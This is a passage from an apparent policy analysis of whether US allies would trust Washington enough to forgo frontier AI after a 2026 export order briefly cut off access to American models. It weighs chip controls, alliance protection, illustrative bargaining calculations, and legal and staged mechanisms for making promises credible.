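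After the order, politicians mostly called for further action. The French company Mistral, the EU's most credible developer, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion in private capital. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a wider partnership. None of these efforts was an operating frontier programme, but Reiners sees the partnership partly as an attempt to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI.

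Chinese models are probably the cheapest hedge against a cut-off. Companies such as DeepSeek publish model weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that a European bank already holds. Reiners considers these models comparable to American ones and much cheaper, although the best American models are still some months ahead. European governments have their own worries about Chinese technology, but an American order meant to keep dangerous abilities from rivals such as China may still push some allied customers towards Chinese models.

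### What the Stanford and Carnegie experts found

Five days after the order, the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held a workshop on AI sovereignty for experts from universities, industry and civil society. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on the workshop and the two institutions' research, considers a bargain in which Washington would offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. An American request that allies forgo frontier AI would need a similar bargain.

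The organisers found three obstacles. The first was that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The organisers concluded that without trust, assurances count for less than the leverage each side holds over the other. The second was that Washington has less reason to make a generous offer to states that have nothing it wants. The third was that many countries worry more about dependence and jobs than about catastrophic risks from AI, so a bargain framed around those risks would not appeal to them much.

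American officials issued the order because they thought a model was dangerous, but most foreign politicians responded by talking about who could cut off access. A government that has heard little about the danger will find it hard to tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

The finding about credibility deserves more caution because it summarises what experts thought without counting how many agreed, and the workshop took place while the models were still off. The organisers also focused mainly on emerging economies and middle powers, such as India and Brazil, most of which have no defence treaty with the United States. Treaty allies have longer experience of American promises and much closer official contacts. But Viola's failure to get a guarantee a week later suggests that the allies' more basic difficulty was that Washington would not make the promise at all.

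Stanford FSI also reports that many countries could meet most of their needs with models that are good enough but not at the frontier, and would want frontier models only for limited purposes. That would make a bargain easier, because Washington could promise narrow access, such as using the best model to defend power grids. It would also reduce Washington's leverage, since an ally that can manage without frontier models most of the time will not concede much for access to them.

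### Whether it was a kill switch

Reiners argues that European fears are overblown. In this view, the order was a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. Reiners adds that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without forcing its most profitable companies to stop serving their customers. Christakis agrees that the public evidence does not support claims of a deliberate attack on Europe.

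The harm to Americans is good evidence for this view. The shutdown frustrated American cybersecurity and technology companies, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported, and Anthropic lost the use of its newest products within days of launching them. Washington also asked no ally for anything in return for restoring access, whereas its tariff threats over Greenland came with a demand. It surely would have made one here too if it had been using the models as leverage.

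The equal treatment ended when officials, after two weeks to draw up exceptions, restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. Foreign partners had to wait even after the legal restriction ended. This may have been ordinary caution, since American agencies know American utilities better, but allies should expect to wait longer than Americans in any future shortage of access, even an unintended one.

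Motive also matters less to a dependent ally than to a commentator. A government can try to avoid deliberate punishment by staying on good terms with the president, as Takaichi did over Iran, but good relations don't protect it from a hurried order about a software flaw. If Reiners is right that officials simply used the only tool they had, a friendlier administration facing a similar report might do the same.

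The cut-off was short, which counts in Washington's favour. American companies wanted their customers back, the government negotiated, and foreigners could use Fable 5 again within three weeks. The interruption was an inconvenience for an office worker in Lyon, but three weeks could be far too long for a government that had closed its own frontier laboratories and put the model into its air defences.

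Reiners thinks the simple remedy is for Washington to guarantee allies access to American AI. The administration has shown little interest. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for Pax Silica, dismissed European ambitions for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive, without addressing Europe's reasons for them. The administration has, however, accepted Reiners's logic on chips. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips for China because it feared that scarcity would help the Chinese company Huawei sell its own.

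### Access in December 2026

Allied companies and citizens can again buy the models that American developers release to the public. Access to the restricted models is more uneven. The EU had a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the start of July. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's first offer, and may use it only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that about 200 organisations, including NATO, were in Glasswing by then.

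By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, it was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and ENISA was not among them. Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1 to test before release either, although comparable American bodies had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the Financial Times believed this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

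Anthropic did not explain its decision, and there is no public evidence that Washington ordered it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials nonetheless feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers. It is hard for those officials to tell whether Anthropic acted by choice or on Washington's orders. Britain had tested the original Mythos before almost any other foreign government, but it had no agreement entitling it to the next model.

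By early December, it was not publicly known which allied governments could use the restricted versions that Anthropic had released since the June cut-off. The EU still had no American guarantee of access to models in mid-October, and there was no public sign by December that it had obtained one. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, due by the end of 2026. The platform will give European experts a place to examine the models they obtain, but American companies, and at times the US government, will still decide which models they get.

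## Whether doubt weakens Washington's power to persuade

The European Union has asked Washington to guarantee its access to American AI, but Washington has never asked an ally to give up frontier AI in return, so no ally has accepted or refused such a bargain. The best available test is to set out why doubt should lead an ally to refuse, then compare each step of that reasoning with how allies have responded to other American requests.

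### The argument in four premises

The argument that doubt weakens Washington runs as follows:

1. Allies want American protection and American AI enough to give up frontier AI of their own for them.
2. They doubt that Washington would keep supplying either.
3. Their doubt makes the offer worth less to them.
4. Washington has no other reward or threat that would make up the difference.

If all this is true, Washington can persuade fewer allies than it could if they trusted it. The claim about other rewards and threats is the weakest, because Washington controls the supply of AI chips and some allies fear losing its protection.

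Most allies want what Washington could offer. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives several reasons for a country without frontier models to buy them from abroad. Without them, its companies would lose business to rivals with better AI, and its officials would struggle with a flood of AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges. Criminals and hostile states would also attack it with near-frontier models, and it could hardly defend itself with worse ones.

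The United Arab Emirates, which has no defence treaty with Washington, has already made a similar trade, though it never promised to stay away from frontier AI. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in data centres.

If frontier AI matters this much, an ally might decide that it needs its own. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. Their treasuries would have to pay much of that, and Leicht does not expect them to agree. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure. Most allies that agreed to forgo frontier AI would therefore be giving up a programme they could not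 afford. They should be willing to make that trade, but Washington would gain little from it.

Allies' doubts are real but vary, and an ally may doubt one part of the offer more than another. Leicht distinguishes between an AI supplier that keeps raising its prices, one that rations access when computing power is scarce, and one that cuts a customer off completely. Washington briefly cut off foreign customers in June 2026. Its trade deals are more like the supplier that raises prices, because the deals survived while Washington's demands grew.

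Allies keep signing agreements with the United States, which suggests some trust, but these have mostly been agreements that they could carry out slowly, leave easily or benefit from in any case, such as Pax Silica and the defence spending pledge. Disbanding a frontier laboratory is harder to undo, so an ally may trust Washington enough to sign those agreements but not enough to forgo frontier AI.

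An ally weighs Washington's offer against what would happen if it refused, and doubt about US commitments can make both look worse. The offer seems worth less if the ally doubts that Washington will keep its word, but a government that fears abandonment may also be more anxious to please.

### How much trust an ally needs

A small calculation, purely illustrative and with invented numbers, shows how these considerations fit together. It measures every outcome against the ally's position today. Let *q* be the chance that Washington keeps the bargain, and *G* its value to the ally if Washington does. *L* is the ally's loss if Washington breaks the bargain after the ally has forgone frontier AI, and *F* is the value of refusing. Accepting is then worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. The ally should accept when this is at least *F*, which means when

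*q* ≥ (*F* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 8 and *F* is 2. Then *q* must reach 10/18, or about 0.56, so the ally should accept only if it thinks Washington is more likely than not to keep its word.

Now suppose the ally could not build a competitive model. If it refused, it would still depend on foreign AI and would have annoyed Washington, so *F* might be −4. Then *q* needs to be only 4/18, or about 0.22, so this ally should accept even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that Washington will break the bargain.

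*F* also includes any American protection the ally would keep after refusing. If the second ally had expected to lose protection worth 6 but learned that it would keep it, *F* would rise from −4 to 2 and the threshold would go back up to 0.56. An ally that fully trusts its defence treaty can therefore refuse more safely than one that doesn't.

Doubt changes the ally's decision only if it takes *q* below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.56, a fall in confidence from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the decision, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 or from 0.4 to 0.2 does not. Nobody can tell from polls showing declining trust how many governments would change their decision, because the polls do not measure what each would gain or lose.

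Washington could try to make up for lost trust with a bigger offer. In the first example, *G* would have to rise from 10 to 12 if *q* were 0.5, to about 25 if *q* were 0.3, and to 92 if *q* were 0.1. A bigger offer can therefore compensate for mild doubt but hardly for deep doubt. It would also be harder for Washington to keep, which might lower *q* again.

The calculation probably understates how much trust an ally would want, because it treats a gamble as equal to its average result. A minister whom voters would blame for a disaster is likely to be more cautious.

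### Protection as a bargaining tool

Washington has already promised to protect its treaty allies, so repeating the promise gives them no new reason to forgo frontier AI. Protection can persuade an ally to do so only if the ally thinks Washington is more likely to help it after it complies than after it refuses.

Suppose again that protection is worth 10 to an ally, and that the ally sees a 90% chance of receiving it whatever it does about AI. The inducement to comply is then zero. If Washington threatens to reconsider its commitment, the ally might lower its estimate for refusal to 30%. Protection would then be worth 9 on average if the ally complies and 3 if it refuses, so the inducement would be 6.

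But the ally has also learned that Washington will bargain with its protection. If it now thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting help if it complies, the inducement to comply falls to 2. An ally that sees a 10% chance of help whether or not it complies loses no protection by refusing.

Protection gives Washington no leverage over an ally that trusts the United States completely or not at all. It gives the most leverage over an ally that believes both the threat to withdraw protection and the promise to maintain it, the combination Gerzhoy found in West Germany.

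It is difficult to make an ally believe both the threat and the promise to hold back if it complies. Pauly finds in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time, and that they often fail because the target expects punishment even if it complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the more believable a state makes its threat, the less others believe its promise. For example, a president who withdraws a brigade to prove that he is serious also gives the ally reason to doubt a promise to keep troops there.

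Pauly studied South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which was a US treaty ally when it was pressured. An ally has more reason to expect fair treatment after complying, since Washington still wants its bases and trade. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a state's power and its reputation for restraint determine whether others believe its assurances. The United States has power, but its reputation for restraint has suffered. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, argue that the administration's continued coercion of allies undermines the trust that makes alliance commitments credible. They point out that even Denmark's annual intelligence outlook now describes how the United States uses economic pressure.

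Washington may not have to state the threat. Trump's refusal to say whether he would defend NATO's members already encourages them to think that pleasing him might help. But an unstated threat works only if allies see a connection between their conduct and their protection. American troop deployments have given them little evidence of that connection; one brigade, for example, never reached Poland, despite the country's high defence spending. A government that thinks its protection depends on the president's mood has little reason to give up an AI programme in return for it.

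### A promise that may weaken after the ally complies

American promises are more believable while Washington needs its allies, and advanced AI may reduce that need. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the United States currently needs countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to help it stay ahead of China. American superintelligence could end this dependence. Forethought imagines, as an example, the United States producing 99% of the world's output. As the American lead grew, allies would depend more on the bargain, but they would lose leverage and Washington would have less reason to keep it.

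A small yearly risk adds up. If Washington has a 5% chance of breaking the bargain each year, it has about a 60% chance of keeping it for ten years, just above the illustrative threshold of 56%. If the yearly risk doubles after five years because Washington needs its allies less, the chance falls to about 46% and the ally should refuse. This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because it treats a breach in the tenth year as just as bad as one in the first, before the ally has benefited.

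Allies might not become that helpless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI with the full range of human abilities would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A state could not realistically test a strike that had to destroy all of an enemy's warheads, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep them off computer networks. If Fearon is right, France and Britain could deter an invasion with their nuclear weapons however far they fell behind in AI, but Poland, Japan and South Korea have no such weapons.

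Forethought also gives allies a reason to accept a bargain. It advises them to help Washington now in return for continued access, and it does not recommend that they develop frontier AI, since they would find it very hard to catch up. If their bargaining power will shrink whether or not they give up frontier AI, refusing to give it up will not preserve that power. An ally that could never compete should then try to negotiate concessions for its restraint while Washington still has a reason to offer them.

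### The case that fear produces compliance

Allies may be easier to persuade when they fear that Washington will abandon them. Blankenship (2024) argues in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* that allies' dependence gives Washington influence over matters ranging from their trade policies to their interest in nuclear weapons, and that Washington loses this influence as they become able to defend themselves. Threatening to abandon allies can make them spend more on defence, while criticising them does not. During the 1970s Richard Nixon assured Europeans of his own commitment to NATO but warned that Congress might force him to withdraw troops, and they raised their defence spending.

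According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, threatening to abandon allies works only if they believe the threat and badly need the protection. Distrust of the United States makes the threat more believable. Few governments would have believed Joe Biden if he had threatened to abandon them, but many would believe Trump.

Much of what allies have done since 2025 fits this account, including NATO's 5% pledge and South Korea's $350 billion pledge. Survey experiments in Poland and Germany also support it. American threats of abandonment increased support for military spending, while criticism of allies that spent too little did not. Assurances of protection did not reduce support for spending, so Washington may be able to threaten and reassure at the same time.

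Fear may not work as well for AI. In late October 2024, researchers surveyed 2,973 people in Britain, Germany and Sweden. Some read that Trump was likely to win the US election and had said he would not protect allies who missed their spending target. Others read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and would stand by NATO. The threat made people more willing to raise defence spending, but it also made them less willing to keep cooperating through NATO, less confident that its members would help against Russia, and more attracted to national autonomy in defence.

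Fear seems to make people want their country to rely on itself. In defence, this leads allies to spend more, as Washington wants. A country that reacted the same way over AI would want its own frontier model.

The evidence on nuclear weapons, the closer comparison, is less discouraging for Washington. The European officials and experts surveyed in 2023–24 reacted less strongly to a threat that higher spending could avert than to an unconditional American departure. Most said the US alliance was the main reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons. Those respondents thought an unconditional departure would make their government more likely to pursue them, but did not clearly think a conditional threat would. A threat that an ally can avoid by complying may therefore do limited damage.

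An ally acting out of fear is also more likely to sign an agreement than to keep cooperating. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, warns that an ally facing threats without reassurance may carry on a secret nuclear programme while under American protection. An ally could hide an AI programme more easily than a nuclear one.

Korda also thought American influence over allies was declining because they trusted the United States less and depended on it less. European rearmament has since reduced military dependence further. In AI, though, allies depend heavily on American companies, above all for chips.

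### Chips as a substitute for trust

Washington would not need to persuade an ally to forgo frontier AI if it could block the ally's access to chips. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would need at least 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Buying them and putting them in secure data centres would take $275–300 billion of the $500 billion. Nvidia is an American company, and US export law also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An ally could not easily rent enough computing power outside the United States, which had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025, compared with China's 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

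In its last days, the Biden administration came close to using this power on allies. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left 18 close allies unrestricted and capped the number of chips that most other countries could import. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Poland was in the second group and could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced processors. It could double this by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's, and approved national companies could apply for more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel "bitterly" slighted.

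Poland was using less than a tenth of its 50,000-chip allowance, so the cap would not have reduced its current use. But that allowance is less than 2% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that countries in Poland's group should forget about developing their own superintelligence. Without the larger allowances for companies, the rule would have kept Poland from developing frontier AI without Warsaw having to promise anything or believe any promise in return.

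Industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The new regulation adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared chips were being diverted. Thailand is a US treaty ally. Washington imposed no similar country-wide requirement on Poland, South Korea, Japan, France, Britain or Canada, but it kept its worldwide rule on foreign-made chips, which it could still use against them.

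Under the superintelligence ban that Scher and colleagues propose, a country that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips, whether or not it trusted American promises. In the illustrative calculation, losing that access would lower *F*, so the ally would need less trust to accept.

Control of chips is Washington's best means of making up for lost trust. Its main weakness is that the United States needs its allies to make the chips. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, materials and memory that American technology companies depend on. Leicht suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these if Washington blocked their frontier project, which would also give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for them. Leicht considers this very risky because the allies would be using their main source of leverage on one project. Brookings advises against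 using supplies as pressure at all, but expects mutual dependence to encourage restraint on both sides.

Nvidia also wants as many customers as possible, and the administration has been reluctant to restrict the company's sales even to China. The administration might allow sales to a European project that it did not expect to succeed.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. They may be right about models, given how good the freely available Chinese ones are. But allies asked to forgo frontier AI could still use those models. Washington would only need to prevent allies from training frontier models themselves, and chip controls are better suited to that than to stopping the spread of existing models.

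Chip controls cannot make an ally cooperate in other ways. A government cut off from chips might still refuse to admit inspectors or to stop its scientists from publishing new training methods. It might also turn to China. Forethought argues that allies should be prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington denies them adequate access to American AI. Keeping an ally off the frontier could then strengthen China, Washington's main rival.

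The administration may use softer methods first. Brookings expects it to react even to a modest joint programme by US allies, perhaps by putting conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts or using security relationships to discourage participation. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that signatories of Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July, but the wording could also apply to a joint AI project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

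### Six allies compared

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that no mid-sized economy can close the gap with the United States alone, and proposes a joint programme instead. But the gap is much smaller for some allies than for others, and allies also differ in how much they need American protection. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Ally | Exposure to attack | Dependence on Washington | Ability to build frontier AI |
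|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | High: borders Russia and Belarus | High for defence and chips | Low |
| South Korea | High: borders North Korea | High for defence and chips, but supplies memory chips in return | Moderate: several capable national models |
| Japan | High: close to China, North Korea and Russia | High for defence and chips, but supplies chip materials in return | Moderate: strongest in robotics and industry |
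| France | Lower: has its own nuclear weapons | Low for defence, high for chips | Moderate: one established developer, Mistral |
| Britain | Lower: has its own nuclear weapons | Moderate for defence, high for chips | Moderate: strong researchers, few large companies of its own |
| Canada | Low | High for trade and chips | Low to moderate: strong researchers and one established developer, Cohere |

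Poland is probably the ally that would need the least trust in Washington to forgo frontier AI. It has long doubted that Western Europe would defend it, as Blankenship notes, so it has no good replacement for US protection. It would also be giving up little. In November 2024 its government announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, including a Polish language model, but that sum is tiny by frontier standards. Washington has the most leverage over Poland, but a Polish promise would hardly change who builds frontier AI.

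Canada is also a weak competitor, but an offer of American protection is unlikely to persuade it. The United States would have to defend North America for its own sake, so Canadians have little reason to believe a threat to leave them undefended. Washington would have to rely on trade and access to AI, and Carney is already trying to make those relationships less one-sided. Leicht lists Canada with the EU and Australia as the most likely members of an allied frontier project.

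France has the strongest reasons to refuse. It built its own nuclear arsenal to avoid relying on American protection, and it initially opposed EU membership of Pax Silica. Recent doubts about Washington have probably changed little, since a French government would have been reluctant to make this bargain even with Obama. But France is less independent in AI than in nuclear weapons. Brookings reports that Mistral increasingly sells computing capacity and hosts other companies' models, and that it relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

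Britain depends on Washington more than France does, partly because its nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Britain also let Google buy DeepMind, the country's leading AI company, in 2014, a sale Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Leicht thinks Washington could draw Britain away from an allied project by offering investment in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Access to AI would therefore probably do more to persuade Britain than another promise of protection.

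Doubt could make the most difference in Japan and South Korea, which have useful AI programmes to give up and would lose a great deal if Washington abandoned them. Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so it would be far smaller than Leicht's frontier project and exposed to American controls. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to its science ministry. Brookings finds the Korean results striking for a country with so much less to spend, though it does not rate the models as equal to the best.

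Leicht doubts that either country would reliably join an allied frontier project, because both need American security guarantees. This supports the view that fear produces restraint, and Washington would not have to ask for it. But Seoul can stay out of such a project this year and join later if its view of the United States changes. A formal promise to forgo frontier AI would remove that option, so Seoul would need to trust Washington to keep supplying both protection and AI for as long as the promise lasted.

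## Making promises believable without relying on trust

South Korea or Poland would need less trust in Washington if breaking the bargain would seriously harm the United States, or if Washington had already delivered much of what it promised. Several remedies work in one of these ways, though most would protect an ally's access to AI better than its territory.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a promise believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break it, typically because voters would punish them for backing down. They can also sink costs by spending money in advance that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example to move troops.

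Tying hands carries no penalty if the leader keeps the promise, but sunk costs are gone either way. In Fearon's model, leaders therefore do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either method, so Fearon treats it as a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do.

Sending troops has some of both effects. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army costs money whatever the outcome, but also makes backing down less attractive because it improves the chance of winning. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing is possible again.

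*Signaling Alliance Commitments* compares the two methods using data on nuclear weapons stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, and putting the weapons on the ally's territory did not add to the deterrent effect. This favours tying hands, but the study measures the effect on enemies, and a treaty that deters an enemy may not reassure an ally. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured.

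Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments bind themselves at all, and argues that they keep their commitments flexible because a binding one could draw them into the wrong war. The discretion that NATO's Article 5 gives its members fits this view well. A promise of access to AI carries no such danger, so Washington might be more willing to bind itself on access to models than on going to war. But in June 2026 officials wanted to withdraw a model within hours because they thought it was dangerous, and any president will want to keep the power to do that.

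The penalty from voters that Fearon describes is also weaker when a president breaks a promise about AI. Americans might punish a president who let North Korea overrun the South, but few would notice if South Korean hospitals lost access to an American AI model. Someone else would have to impose the penalty, such as American courts, American companies or the allies themselves.

### Treaties and laws that bind later presidents

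A law can bind future presidents, so it is the most direct answer to an ally's doubt about the next administration. The best example is the 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also forbids spending public money on a withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days beforehand. The law may yet be tested, since Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

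Congress might struggle to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) explains that in 2020 the Justice Department claimed the president alone has the power to leave treaties and Congress cannot restrict that power. The claim concerned the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members conduct unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The first Trump administration ignored this requirement, and Congress took no formal action afterwards.

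The courts may not help either. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought it was a political question that judges should leave alone. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter, but wrote that if it had, the Court would have had to decide the case. The 2023 law is the kind of formal opposition Powell had in mind. In 2012 the Court ruled that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's powers over foreign affairs, so a court would be more likely to hear such a case today.

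It might be harder to find someone entitled to sue. Plaintiffs must show a specific injury of their own, and courts have often dismissed suits by members of Congress who complained that a president had bypassed them. According to the legal website Lawfare, the law's drafters wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. An early Senate version set out how either chamber could authorise a lawsuit, but lawmakers dropped this from the final text.

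*The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that a court could suspend a withdrawal, but only if it acted before Washington formally notified NATO's members. After that, the treaty's one-year countdown would continue regardless. The 180-day warning should leave enough time if the president gives it, though the Open Skies case suggests he might not. If the courts declined to intervene, Congress could cut off money, block nominations or, at the extreme, impeach the president. PISM also notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the likely defendant in such a case, was one of the law's main sponsors.

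Even if Congress enforced the law perfectly, it would not oblige a president to send help, and neither would the troop floor for Europe.

A law on AI access might be easier to enforce because more people would have grounds to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statute can create a legal right whose violation is enough to let someone sue. Congress could require the Commerce Department to justify any restriction on a treaty ally, and let the affected customers and American suppliers challenge it in court. Importers overturned the IEEPA tariffs by suing, but the ruling came more than ten months after Trump announced the reciprocal rates. A bank that lost access to its AI model would need it back within days. The law would also need an emergency exception, which an alarmed official could easily invoke.

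### Mutual dependence

An ally can penalize Washington for breaking a promise if it controls something Washington needs. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, written shortly after the State Department announced Pax Silica, recommends rebuilding American alliances so that allies supply chip-making equipment, minerals and advanced manufacturing in return for close involvement in American AI. Leicht concedes that such alliances would be more open to renegotiation than the old ones. But they should survive changes of government better than alliances based on shared values, as long as the allies keep producing something America wants. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to export its best AI to allies without getting something in return, either.

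The obvious example is ASML, the Dutch company that alone sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines' owners also rely on ASML for parts and maintenance. If Washington cut off Dutch access to AI models, the Netherlands could slow the supply of machines that American chip factories need. This threat would work against any president, so it addresses doubts about later administrations as well as the fear of new conditions.

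This leverage may work only once, though. If the Dutch government stopped maintenance until Washington restored access, it might well succeed, but Washington would then spend heavily on a substitute, and each later threat would be weaker. China responded in much the same way when export controls cut it off from the best machines. This problem applies less to the possibility of an embargo than to an actual one, and the possibility can restrain Washington for years without anyone mentioning it. ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a working product, so a rival would probably not appear within one presidential term.

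Leicht worries more that Washington is already trying to bring home the industries it asks allies to contribute. An ally may conclude that the bargain will last only until American factories open, and that sharing technology will help them open sooner. If ASML helped to develop and manufacture its machines at scale in the United States, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. ASML also depends on American components, including light-source technology from California, so either government could stop production.

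Washington may also tie technology to other disputes, as it has done with tariffs. When Leicht was writing, it had reportedly stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain while seeking concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. Leicht thinks Pax Silica will fail unless the whole administration negotiates with more discipline.

Some allies also have much less to withhold than others. Poland has no equivalent of ASML, and it would be unwise to count on the Netherlands to put its most valuable company at risk on Poland's behalf.

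### Exchanges in stages

Washington could sink costs by delivering part of the reward first. For instance, it might help build a data centre in South Korea and leave a copy of a model's weights with a licensed Korean body. Seoul would then agree not to train models above a set limit for a year, Washington would supply newer chips and a newer model, and the two would repeat the exchange. This is one of the few remedies for doubts about Washington's ability to deliver, because a shortage of computing power in Virginia would not reduce the capacity of a data centre near Seoul. Ammunition stores and missile factories on allied soil address the same doubts about military help.

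Dividing the exchange into small steps limits what an ally can lose at once. In the earlier illustrative calculation, reducing the ally's loss from 8 to 2 would lower the confidence it needs from 56% to about 33%. Each side also has a reason to keep its word while valuable steps remain. If both know which step is the last, either may cheat on it, and the other, expecting that, may cheat on the step before, but an exchange that continues for as long as the ally forgoes frontier AI has no last step.

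Restraint is harder to deliver in instalments than money. An ally would be safer starting with a step that is easy to reverse, such as pausing the construction of larger clusters while its existing teams keep working.

Every stage also gives Washington a chance to add a condition. If it has already delivered the chips, the ally can refuse the condition and keep using them, though only for a few years. But a large stock of chips would also let the ally break its own promise, so Washington would hesitate to hand them over before it could check how the ally used them.

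### Terms for leaving

Even if an ally cannot stop Washington from breaking its promise, it may be able to withdraw its own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a hypothetical cap on training computation signed by NATO's members and China might end, and proposes a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap in steps, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

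Finke derives the notice period from construction times. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and started building, members that gave notice at once would therefore still have time to stay ahead. Finke includes the exit clause mainly for this situation and would leave it out if no outsider could catch up.

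Allies could adapt withdrawal clauses to cover broken promises, but the wording would matter. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". If an AI agreement copied those words, Poland could probably withdraw if the United States cut off its access to models, but probably not if American troops left the country, even if their presence had been its main reason for signing. An ally that accepts limits in return for protection would need the agreement to mention the protection.

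It would also need a way to establish that Washington had broken its promise. International law lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but the two sides rarely agree that one has occurred. Other members may also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid, as many states still do with North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the NPT.

An automatic rule would leave less to argue about. For example, the cap could stop applying to an ally whenever it lost access to the listed models for more than ten days in a year. That would have released allies from the cap during the June 2026 cut-off, whatever the motive. If the rule also limited price rises and added demands, it would cover unwillingness, new conditions and later presidents.

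An ally can use its right to resume only if it has kept its chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues' draft would make an ally surrender its large clusters when it withdraws, which would remove most of the value of leaving. The threat to leave would also worry Washington only if the ally could become a serious competitor, as Japan or South Korea might.

Washington would also want the right to leave, and it has used exit clauses before. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. If every member could leave on four months' notice, an ally would have more flexibility but would have to worry that Washington might leave too. One answer is to let an ally leave at once if Washington breaks a promise, while requiring Washington to give longer notice.

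### Chips that can prove what they did

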